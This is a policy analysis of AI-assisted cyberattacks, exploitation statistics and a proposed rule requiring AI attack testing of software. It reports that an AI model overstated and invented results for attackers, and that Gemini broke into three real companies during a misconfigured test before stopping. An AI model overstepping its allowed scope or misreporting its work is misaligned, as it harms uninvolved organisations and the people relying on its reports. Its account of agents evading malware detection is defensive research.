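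The November figure is harder to interpret because Clubic's 1.4 percent may be the first-half figure, in which case it isn't evidence about the autumn. If attackers really had started using 1,400 flaws by November, about 900 of those came after June, or 200 a month, compared with 83 a month in the first half of the year. At the earlier pace, the total would be about 870 and the share less than 0.9 percent.

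The share is an unreliable measure anyway. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws that became known as exploited during a period, some of them years old, by the number recorded in that period. A burst of recording immediately lowers the share, even if attackers carry on as before. New flaws have also had little time to attract attackers. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had counted just over 67,000 flaws for the year as of September, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. If the counts are comparable, about a third of the flaws in the November total had been public for roughly two months or less.

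A fairer comparison gives every flaw the same amount of time. Garrity counts about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 that attackers used within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Attackers used about as many flaws as before, even though they had far more new ones to choose from. This is decent evidence against the idea that they use every flaw they can, and it is what we would expect under the work-averse model if exploits still take work. But the period ended in June, and Garrity thinks exploitation may catch up as models with strong hacking skills become more widely available.

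### Counts that did rise

Other researchers found much faster growth. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August 2026. Greig reports that Google's team found 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's growth figure as almost 100 percent, perhaps because that figure is relative to the same months of 2025.

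Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws had already doubled in 2025. Google's count of zero-days rose less, from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, and remained below the 2023 total of 100 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Google warns that these totals include only the cases it tracks and can change as researchers discover old incidents.

| What the researchers counted | Earlier period | Later period |
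|---|---|---|
| Flaws newly known to be exploited (Garrity) | about 450, second half of 2025 | 495, first half of 2026 |
| Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period, Google's data (Greig) | 127 in 2025, or 10.6 a month | 141 from January to August 2026, or 17.6 a month |
| Serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation (Rapid7) | 71 in 2024 | 146 in 2025 |
| Exploited zero-days, Google's data (Paganini) | 78 in 2024 | 90 in 2025 |

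The counts probably differ because the companies track different software. VulnCheck's list is much longer and includes many plugins for small websites, while Rapid7 counts only serious flaws. If attackers have sped up mainly in exploiting serious flaws in important products, both companies' figures could be right. In that case, cheap execution has so far mostly brought more attacks on targets attackers already preferred.

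However, a third of the newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in early 2026 were in programs for managing websites, including WordPress plugins, a larger share than in the past. Many plugins are the sort of little-used software that Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to target once exploits became cheap. The increase could also come from the same companies registering more of these flaws.

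Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers turning known flaws into exploits quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think it may be easier for attackers to have AI work out what a patch fixed than to look for an unknown flaw. This fits the prices in published tests, since most of those tests start with a known flaw.

Attackers don't seem especially drawn to flaws that AI discovered. Garrity found 1,061 recorded vulnerabilities credited to AI, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent. This is little evidence of how many attackers use AI, since most of these discoveries came from people who wanted the flaws fixed. One of the 14 appears to be a serious flaw that an AI research agent found on its own in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week.

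### Faster, for the flaws attackers want

Garrity reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Like Google Cloud's average, these figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited.

The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in early 2026. The number used within a month barely changed, so the drop in the median seems to come mainly from flaws that attackers began using one to four months after publication. AI could explain this, because attackers can have an agent spend an afternoon on an exploit that wasn't worth a week of a specialist's time. But the surge in recording could produce some of the same effect, because it lowers the average age of recorded flaws.

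The numbers still differ greatly from Google Cloud's minus seven days for serious break-ins. VulnCheck's list covers everything from company firewalls to hobbyists' websites. A few zero-days that attackers used for months before a patch also shift an average much more than a median.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes attackers who start scanning for a new flaw even sooner, within minutes of its announcement. These scans are weak evidence that AI has led to more attempted attacks, because scanning cost almost nothing before AI and attackers don't necessarily attack the vulnerable machines they find.

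### Published exploits that nobody used

VulnCheck's figures also suggest that attackers had not used most of the 2025 flaws that had published exploits. The company tracked more than 14,000 exploits covering more than 10,000 of that year's flaws. By the end of December, attackers had used about 1 percent of all the year's flaws, or about 480. Even if every one of those had a published exploit, they would make up less than 5 percent of the flaws with published exploits.

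Much of the AI-generated code among these exploits was broken or fake, which makes the result less striking. The problem has grown since. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's staff review exploits posted online. By mid-August 2026 they had examined more than 17,800 exploits and analyses, about 40 percent ahead of the previous year's pace. The most common reason for rejecting a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site, was that it contained no exploit. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of attempts, though it shows that people will use AI to try things that are free and carry no risk.

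### Thirty targets for a spy service

The best-known case of attackers using AI agents is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

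People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, which involved stealing data, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

Spy services have always wanted secrets from organisations like these, and the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools. The kind of attack was old, but it needed much less human labour because AI did work that people used to do. Anthropic believes it was the first documented attack on this scale that ran largely without human intervention.

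The group also had to check everything Claude claimed, and token prices don't include that work. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check these claims on other people's live systems, which is riskier than checking on a private copy.

Most of the roughly 30 attempts apparently failed, and we know about them only because the attackers used a model hosted by Anthropic. Without Anthropic's records, the public might have heard of a few unconnected break-ins, or of none.

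### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices (firewalls for company networks) in more than 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker with low to medium skill who used at least two commercial AI services to plan the operation, write tools and run it. GAO seems to include the same campaign among its examples, although its summary mentions only "several devices".

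The attacker got into the firewalls by guessing passwords, an old method, and didn't exploit any vulnerability in them. Their owners had left the controls reachable from the internet, behind weak or reused passwords and no second login check. The attacker had little ability, but Amazon's investigators would previously have expected an attack on this scale only from a much larger and more skilled team.

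Amazon could see the failures too, because the attacker had left plans and notes on an unprotected server. The notes record repeated failures to exploit known vulnerabilities, usually because the target had installed the patch or the exploit didn't suit the system. AI let the attacker try many more targets, but he still gave up on those with decent defences and moved to easier ones, which is consistent with Herley's and Allodi's work.

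The campaign also partly supports Schneier's worry that AI gives unskilled people the ability to attack. The attacker broke into several organisations and went after their backups, as attackers often do shortly before deploying ransomware, but he couldn't adapt when the AI's plan went wrong. Amazon doesn't report that anyone paid a ransom.

### A zero-day with perhaps no victims

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let attackers who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. Google had high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code looked like a textbook example and included an invented severity score.

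Well-known criminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch, and Google thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with their use of the exploit. This case may not count as an attempt under the definition used here.

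If there was one, it was of a familiar type, because criminals have used zero-days on many victims before. The case is still better evidence for the middle version of the claim than for the other two. These criminals were planning to use a zero-day in a mass campaign instead of saving it for a valuable target, which we would expect if zero-days were becoming cheap to replace. But one plan doesn't show that other criminals are doing the same.

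### Searching everything

By the summer of 2026, some criminals were working on a scale closer to "aim at everything". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. One French-speaking operator, a suspected affiliate of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for login secrets. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

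Nobody could have inspected 1.8 million apps by hand, and few criminals would have bothered to choose such obscure ones. The operator tried every app on one list, but with only one idea for an attack. The aim was also conventional, since the group steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. At an energy company, the criminals claimed that they could control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes. A saboteur might use such control to do damage, but these attackers wanted money.

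The attackers had plenty of ways to collect money. In Anthropic's records, one claimed that two of the companies he was extorting had paid him legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000.

The same Anthropic report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malicious programs, and rebuilt any that were detected. GAO gives a similar example from June 2026, in which an attacker built a laboratory of AI agents to test programs against security products. Attackers have always tried to evade detection, but once defenders learned to recognise a group's tools, skilled people had to spend time replacing them. If that delay disappears, attackers lose less when they are detected, and detection had seemed one of the limits that cheap execution was least likely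 to remove. Anthropic says this is true "at least in theory", and doesn't measure how much longer the group stayed hidden.

### How many attackers use AI?

The most quoted figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. CSIS cautions that most of these attacks used existing methods. The figure also rises when more attackers adopt AI, even if the total number of attacks stays the same. For example, if ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks a year and the number of gangs using AI grows from three to six, attacks by gangs that use AI double from 300 to 600 while the total stays at 1,000.

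Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the person behind it, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the last six.

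They admit that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose the 832 because there was enough detail to classify what each had done, so the study can't show whether the total number of attackers grew. About 69 percent of the 832 used the model to develop tools, mainly malicious programs, but only 6.5 percent used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most were therefore still using AI for preparation, at least until March 2026.

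All 13,873 actions in the study fitted into ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of known attack techniques. This isn't strong evidence that attackers were doing nothing new, because the researchers classified the actions by matching them to the catalogue, and a broad enough category can include a new idea. The researchers themselves argue that the catalogue has no entry for what made the Chinese campaign dangerous, which was an agent linking many ordinary steps together.

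Evidence from criminals themselves is less complete. CSIS cites leaked conversations in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to write phishing messages. A criminal AI service called Xanthorox sells for as little as $300, but CSIS finds that tools like this often produce faulty code and that less skilled buyers can't spot the faults. It expects moderately skilled groups to gain most, because they know enough to check the output and previously lacked the people to work as fast as AI allows. Google's researchers report that attackers, like everyone else, most often use AI to look things up and fix problems.

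Some attackers don't pay for their tokens. Google describes criminals who automatically register accounts to exploit free trials. In the ShinyHunters cases, one attacker stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The published prices of an attack overstate what these attackers pay.

CSIS concludes that AI makes existing methods "faster, cheaper, and more accessible", and GAO similarly concludes that it magnifies traditional attacks. Both support the weak version of the claim, but neither counts attempts, and GAO bases its examples on industry reports, which favour striking cases. CSIS's judgement that autonomous attacks are "largely aspirational" also looks dated. It rested partly on how rare the Chinese campaign was, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated,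 including lone individuals. Anthropic calls its cases "the most notable and novel" it has found, so they can't establish how common such attacks are. Even in these cases, the attackers' aims were theft, extortion and spying.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

A few incidents in 2026 had no attacker in the usual sense. In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) explains that the exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that the testers had mistakenly left internet access open. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns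 (2026) reports that it apparently took no information. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar incidents.

Nobody chose these victims, expected to profit from them or worried about prison, so the economic limits on attackers didn't apply. They also didn't apply when the Australian's agent cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class.

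## Why require a test before software is bought?

Most of the case for a compulsory test is about how people buy and sell software, and economists and computer scientists had made much of it long before AI agents could hack. It goes roughly like this:

1. Buyers can't see how secure a product is, so sellers gain little by making it secure.
2. Part of the harm from an insecure product falls on people who neither sold it nor bought it.
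3. A seller who finds a flaw before release can fix it before any attacker can use it.
4. Buyers have the most bargaining power just before they buy.
5. AI has made thorough testing cheap, and it exposes products that attackers used to ignore.
6. So regulators or large buyers should require an AI attack test before purchase.

All of the premises have something to them, but some support a rather different rule from a test at the moment of purchase.

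### Buyers can't see security

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) introduced the idea that bad products drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied it to software in *Why Information Security is Hard*, using a simple example. Suppose there are 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so buyers offer about $2,000, the average. Nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, the price drops to $1,000.

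A software company chooses how much to spend on security, whereas a used car is already good or bad when its owner decides to sell. If customers can't see how secure a product is, a company that spends more on security has to charge more for a product that looks the same. So we should expect companies to spend too little on security, rather than expect secure products to vanish.

Software companies blame their customers for insecure software, arguing that buyers who made security a priority would get it, according to The Register's *Britain's cyber agents and industry clash over how to tackle shoddy software* (2025). Buyers do often check the wrong thing. CISA and FBI's *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024) notes that they tend to ask whether the seller protects its own offices and networks, but much less often ask how it makes its products secure. Even then, asking about product security only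 helps if the seller knows the answers.

Anderson and Moore concede in *Information Security Economics* that sometimes "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is". *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 post on the blog Financial Cryptography, uses this to object to the whole comparison with Akerlof's used-car market, since his argument needs a seller who knows more than the buyer. The objection is correct about the model, because Akerlof shows that when both sides are equally ignorant about each car, cars sell at a price that reflects their expected quality and the market survives. But in a software market like that, nobody has a reason to pay for security that neither side can see.

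If sellers know their products' weaknesses, a law could just make them disclose them, but if they don't, somebody has to look first. The best evidence that they often don't know is Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla has an internal team that attacks its own browser, Firefox, yet a single release in 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. If a company this careful missed so many flaws, most others presumably know even less about their own products.

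Akerlof lists guarantees, licences and brand names as market remedies for this sort of ignorance. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, but this probably works less well for software security. The owner of a bad car finds out within months, while a company may never learn that someone broke in, or which product they got in through.

### Harm to people outside the sale

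Even a perfectly informed buyer may pay too little for security. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer user who might happily spend $100 to protect their own machine from attack but wouldn't spend even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon. Economists compare this to pollution because the harm falls on other people.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a flaw will cost a product's buyers $15,000 on average and other people $30,000, and that finding and fixing it costs $20,000. The buyers would rather keep the flaw than pay to fix it, although fixing it would save $25,000 overall.

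Waller (2024), in slides for the NCSC, lists costs "borne by consumers and society at large" among the market's problems. These costs are the main reason to involve a regulator. A large buyer can find out how secure software is by requiring a test, but it will normally demand only as much security as its own losses justify.

Competition is another reason to require a test. Anderson argues that the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational when the first company to win customers tends to keep them. A company that delays its product for a test may lose the market to one that doesn't. A rule would remove that disadvantage against every competitor it covers, but rivals outside the regulator's reach could still skip the test and release sooner.

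### Fixing flaws before release

If a seller fixes a flaw before release, it has to correct only one program. After release, every customer has to install the patch, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for CSIS, reports that the time between the public disclosure of a flaw and a usable attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Organisations take an average of 243 days to patch, according to Healey. Fixing a flaw before release removes the period in which attackers can exploit it while customers have yet to patch.

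But a test before purchase often comes after release, since most products already have customers when a new buyer comes along. If that buyer's test finds a flaw, the seller must patch it for everyone, and customers who are slow to update may be in more danger than before. The argument about timing therefore supports testing each new version before release, whether or not anyone is about to buy it.

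AI can also find flaws in software already in use much faster than developers fix them. When Carlini and colleagues announced Mythos Preview's results in April 2026, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. A seller can delay a new release until its programmers fix the flaws, but it can't easily recall a program that thousands of companies already run.

A more basic doubt is whether testers find the same flaws as attackers. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one bug. Anderson says a defender who tests for 10 million hours finds 100,000 bugs but has only a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's. His assumptions imply about 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance, which is even worse for the defender.

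Anderson and Moore cite evidence that software isn't like this. If it were, a test before release would achieve very little. In one open-source operating system, different people tended to rediscover the same vulnerabilities, and researchers reported new ones in its unchanged core less often over six years. Testers and attackers who use similar AI models may find even more of the same flaws, since both will probably find the easy ones first. Mozilla goes much further and says of defects that "we can finally find them all". That is a bold conclusion to draw from one browser, especially one with a large team to fix whatever the model finds.

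### Bargaining before the sale

A customer can still walk away before signing, but leaving is expensive once it has moved its data into a product and trained its staff to use it. Anderson cites a result from economics that a seller's customer base is worth what it would cost all those customers to switch. If 1,000 customers would each have to spend $5,000 to leave, the seller can extract up to $5 million from them before they go. It therefore has little reason to give existing customers a costly test for free.

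How much this is worth depends on who is buying. In April 2025, the head of information security at JPMorganChase, one of the world's largest banks, complained in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that suppliers put new features ahead of security, and that organisations have "little choice" but to rely on a few leading providers. If a bank that large feels short of alternatives, a dental practice has almost no bargaining power at any stage, and can only benefit from what regulators or bigger customers obtain.

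Opet wrote mainly about software that runs on the seller's computers and that customers use over the internet. The seller can change such software every week, so a test done before signing soon goes out of date. He asks for continuous evidence that security controls work, instead of annual checks. Buyers could write this into the contract while they still have the power to insist. CISA and the FBI similarly recommend that buyers ask questions before buying, put requirements in the contract and keep checking afterwards.

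### What AI adds

Sellers could always have hired people to attack their products, but skilled testers were scarce. Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a free program that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, yet the model found several important flaws in it, including one that dated from 2010. These prices exclude the work of checking and fixing what the model finds, but most software companies could afford a serious search.

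The same fall in cost weakens an old excuse for not testing. The maker of an obscure booking program could once assume, often correctly, that nobody would bother to attack it. AI agents make it worthwhile to attack such programs, which are part of what *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls "the long tail of previously ignored systems".

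Testing software before purchase can be worthwhile even if attackers don't try everything they can imagine. Suppose a product has 1,000 customers, and testing it and fixing the flaws found costs $100,000. Each year, attackers break into one customer through flaws the test would have found, causing $60,000 in losses. Over one year, the test costs $40,000 more than it saves. If attempts double and the same proportion succeed, the test prevents two break-ins and saves $20,000 more than it costs, even if both are ordinary. A product that already suffers two such break-ins a year is worth testing even if attacks don't increase.

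The weak version of the claim, that attackers make more attempts of familiar kinds, therefore strengthens the case for testing products that attackers already target, but it doesn't justify testing everything. Before testing little-used products, we need some evidence that attackers have become interested in them, which is closer to the middle version. So far that evidence is mixed. Someone who believed the strong version would have no reason to exempt any product and would probably waste a lot of money on testing.

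Cheap testing may also make a rule unnecessary. Mozilla tested Firefox without one, and Carlini and colleagues expect that defenders will eventually use models to fix bugs "before new code ever ships". A rule would mainly affect sellers who wouldn't otherwise test, so its value depends on how many of them there are and how many customers they have.

### What a rule would have to settle

A requirement to test software with AI before buying it leaves most of the important decisions open, including which products to cover. It could apply to all software, or only to programs that are reachable from the internet or hold sensitive data. A $20,000 test costs $20 per customer for a product with 1,000 customers, but $1,000 per customer for a product with 20. Anderson and Moore cite research showing that three American laws with security requirements disproportionately burdened small and medium-sized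 businesses. A rule about purchases could also miss free components like FFmpeg, unless it requires sellers to test the free code inside their products.

Someone has to test the software. Sellers know their products best, but a seller who pays for an official evaluation has a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson says this happened under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, and that the results were unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. Dubious sellers may also want certificates more than honest ones do. Anderson and Moore cite a study in which about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those certified by one large company.

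Government testers have the opposite weakness. Under an earlier American scheme, cautious civil servants took so long that products were often out of date when they passed. A sensible compromise might be to charge sellers a fixed fee and have a regulator or a group of buyers assign the tester, who would then gain nothing by being lenient. These testers would need access to the best models, which isn't guaranteed. Surnow reports that only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in its first two months.

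A test's result can depend on which model is used. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A rule requiring tests against "a frontier model" in early 2026 might have allowed either. The rule would also need to set a minimum budget, because a seller could otherwise comply with a single $50 run, even though Anthropic needed a thousand runs to search OpenBSD.

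Access to source code, the human-readable form of a program, makes flaws easier to find and fix, but many sellers treat their code as a trade secret. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects that AI will soon be able to find flaws in a shipped product without the source code. Until then, a test without it may be noticeably weaker. Sellers would presumably rather show their code to one tester under a confidentiality agreement than to every customer who asks.

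The rule could require sellers to fix every flaw above a set severity and disclose the rest to the buyer. Requiring that the tester find nothing would be impractical, because a thorough search of a large program will nearly always find something. People would still argue over which flaws are severe enough to require a fix. When professional contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, they agreed exactly with its severity rating 89 percent of the time and were within one level 98 percent of the time. Even this high level of agreement leaves about one rating in nine in dispute, and sellers will contest those that would delay a release.

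Publishing the details of unfixed flaws helps attackers, but buyers learn nothing from a test if the results stay inside the company. The tester could tell buyers the date, model, budget and number of serious flaws still open, and publish the details once customers have had time to patch. For some unfixed flaws, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of a document describing the flaw. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later what it had found and when. According to Anderson and Moore, one study of public disclosure found that it made sellers fix flaws faster, and that attacks rose at first but reported vulnerabilities declined over time.

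A test goes out of date when the seller changes the product or a better model appears. A full $20,000 test of every monthly release would cost $240,000 a year. Testing only the changed code each month, with a full test once a year or after a big advance in AI, would be much cheaper, but it could miss flaws caused by new code interacting with old code.

### One test or a thousand

Testing would cost much less if the law required it of sellers rather than buyers. Suppose 1,000 companies buy the same program and a thorough test costs $20,000. The buyers would spend $20 million in total if each had to commission its own test, while the seller could commission one test for $20,000 and share the results with all of them.

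| | Every buyer tests | The seller tests once | Buyers share one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per buyer | $20,000 | $20, if the seller passes it on | $20 |
| Who picks the tester | Each buyer | The seller | The buyers together |
| Access to source code | Unlikely | Yes | If the seller agrees |

A thousand separate tests would find some flaws that a single shared test would miss, but the buyers could get most of that benefit by making the shared test bigger. A shared test with ten times the budget would cost $200,000, or 1 percent of the $20 million that separate tests would cost. With separate tests, the seller would also receive hundreds of reports of the same easy flaws, and its programmers would have to sort through them before fixing anything.

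If buyers have to organise a shared test voluntarily, each may wait for somebody else to pay. Anderson and Moore explain that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, those with the most to gain do the work and the others benefit for free. That may be acceptable for a $20,000 test, since a large bank could easily pay for all of it and every other customer would get the fixes. Schneier points out that attackers already spread their costs this way, while defenders who don't share their findings pay for the same research repeatedly.

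All this favours putting the duty to test on sellers, who can also fix what the test finds. Assigning testers independently would address the main argument for putting the duty on buyers instead, which is that buyers have no reason to choose a lenient tester. Buyers would still have to check their own set-up. A shared test of the code in FortiGate firewalls, for example, wouldn't have found the weak passwords that let attackers break into more than 600 of them.

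### Other ways to get safer software

A government could instead make sellers pay for the harm their flaws cause. Liability covers outsiders' losses if they are allowed to sue, and it lets the seller decide whether testing, better programmers or a simpler product would reduce the harm most cheaply. Anderson's favourite example is cash machines. American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security than British banks and suffered much less fraud. This is only a comparison between countries, but it suggests that whoever bears the loss spends more carefully on security.

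Liability is harder to establish for software, because a victim has to show which flaw the attacker used and whether the seller or the customer was at fault. Surnow notes that SolarWinds, whose software spread a major attack in 2020, was not held liable, and that American law has no clear precedent. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *Are new laws required to make software companies liable for poor security?* reports that policy advisers think legislation may be the only way to make secure products worthwhile for suppliers. Liability also applies only after the harm, and a small seller may go bankrupt before it can compensate anyone. A testing rule could support liability, since courts need some standard of reasonable care and a recent, thorough test would be good evidence that the seller met it.

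Insurers could require their customers to use tested software, or charge them more if they don't. Horne (2024), the head of the NCSC, cites insurers' research that organisations with the basic controls in a British government scheme are 92 percent less likely to make a claim. Organisations that adopt the controls are probably more careful in other ways, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. The controls also concern how a customer runs its systems, and an insurer has no direct power over the company that wrote the software. Insurers are also wary of flaws in popular programs, because one flaw can lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Anderson and Moore doubt that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it bear the risks of its software.

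Memory-safe programming languages stop a program from reading or writing parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't touch, a mistake behind many serious vulnerabilities. At least for new software, money is better spent on using these languages than on finding such mistakes one at a time. Guidance that Waller quotes asked manufacturers to publish a plan for memory safety by January 2026.

Sellers who adopt memory-safe languages will have fewer flaws to find, but they will still need to test. Old software is hard to replace. Mozilla helped to develop Rust, the best-known of the newer memory-safe languages, and says it still can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older code. Rust also prevents only certain kinds of flaw, and programmers sometimes have to switch its protections off. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program written in a memory-safe language, in a part where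 the programmers had switched the protections off.

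## Which existing rules already demand attack testing?

Governments, medical regulators, bank supervisors and card companies already require somebody to attack software or search it for weaknesses. In most cases, the test happens after the sale, or the seller runs it and reports the result. The oldest rule comes closest to requiring an independent test before purchase, but it depends on a scoring system that AI agents may disrupt.

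### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and chips. The seller writes a document listing which parts of the product the evaluation covers and what protection they offer. It then pays an accredited laboratory to check those statements, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at one of these laboratories, reports in *SoK* that more than thirty countries recognise the certificates and that American agencies need certified products for national security systems. The American government, a very large buyer, therefore already requires a test before purchase for those systems.

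The evaluation includes an attempt to break the product. When an attack works, the evaluator rates its "attack potential", which is roughly how much an attacker has to bring to it. The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and use the flaw | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 17 for six months, 19 for longer |
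| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if bespoke, 9 if several kinds are bespoke |

The evaluator adds up the points. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Each evaluation has a target, such as resistance to Moderate attackers. The product fails if any working attack falls in the target band or a lower one. A product open to an attack that scores 21 therefore fails an evaluation against High attackers but can pass one against Moderate attackers.

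Evaluations often assume a weak attacker. Patel explains that American evaluations, where every product in a category must meet the same list of requirements, assume an attacker with Basic attack potential. The evaluator searches public sources for known flaws and then tests for what the search suggests. Sweden's certification body says in FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* that an evaluation at this level doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

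The score measures how difficult an attack is, not whether anyone would attempt it. An attacker's motivation adds no points. The manual treats motivation separately because it is hard to turn into a probability of attack.

### What happens to the score when AI does the work

AI agents affect two of the five factors directly, time and expertise. Suppose an expert needs 22 days, the median in RAND's study of exploit development, to attack a firewall whose documentation is public, with easy access and an ordinary computer. The score, in the order of the table, is

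4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11

This is Enhanced-Basic, so a firewall evaluated against Basic attackers passes. If an agent lets a merely proficient person do the same job in a day, the score becomes

0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4

Now the firewall fails at every level, although nobody has changed a line of its code.

Software that attackers can reach over a network is the most exposed, because nearly all its points come from time and expertise. An attack on a chip can also score points for other requirements. Suppose one takes an expert three months and needs sensitive design information, moderate access and specialised equipment. It scores 31, or Beyond High. If AI cut the points for time and expertise to zero, the attack would still score 15, or Moderate. The chip would fail an evaluation against Moderate or High attackers but could pass the easier ones. The score could fall by another seven points if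 an agent could work out the design from the finished chip.

The time scale is also uneven. Cutting a month to a day lowers the score by 4 points, but cutting six months to a month lowers it by 13. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes a similar scale for cars, where the score can fall by up to 16 points once somebody publishes an attack on a component, because followers need much less time and expertise. The bands for high, medium and low are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide. An AI agent might have much the same effect even if nobody has published the attack.

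The manual does anticipate part of the problem, noting that software can substitute for time and that people sometimes create and freely distribute attack tools that need little expertise. An evaluator could also count the agent as equipment. An open-weight model would presumably be standard equipment and earn no points. Mythos Preview looked more like bespoke equipment while only selected partners could use it, because that category includes things with controlled distribution. The attack would then earn 7 points, but would lose them as soon as a comparable model became freely available.

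Some defences hold up better. The manual's own worked example is a terminal with short number codes that locks after several wrong guesses. Guessing a code takes about 42 hours on average, and an AI can't hurry the lock. (The whole attack still scores only 1 point, so this is not a great comfort.)

Certifiers have started to discuss AI. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists agentic AI as a "new topic" in judging how long an attack takes. GlobalPlatform is an industry body for secure chips and devices, and O'Donoghue chairs its group of attack experts. He complains that certifiers apply a scoring method designed for smartcards to other kinds of products. But the smartcard method suits AI well in one way, because it scores finding an attack separately from using it. A single score for both can hide how little effort each further attack takes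 once the exploit exists.

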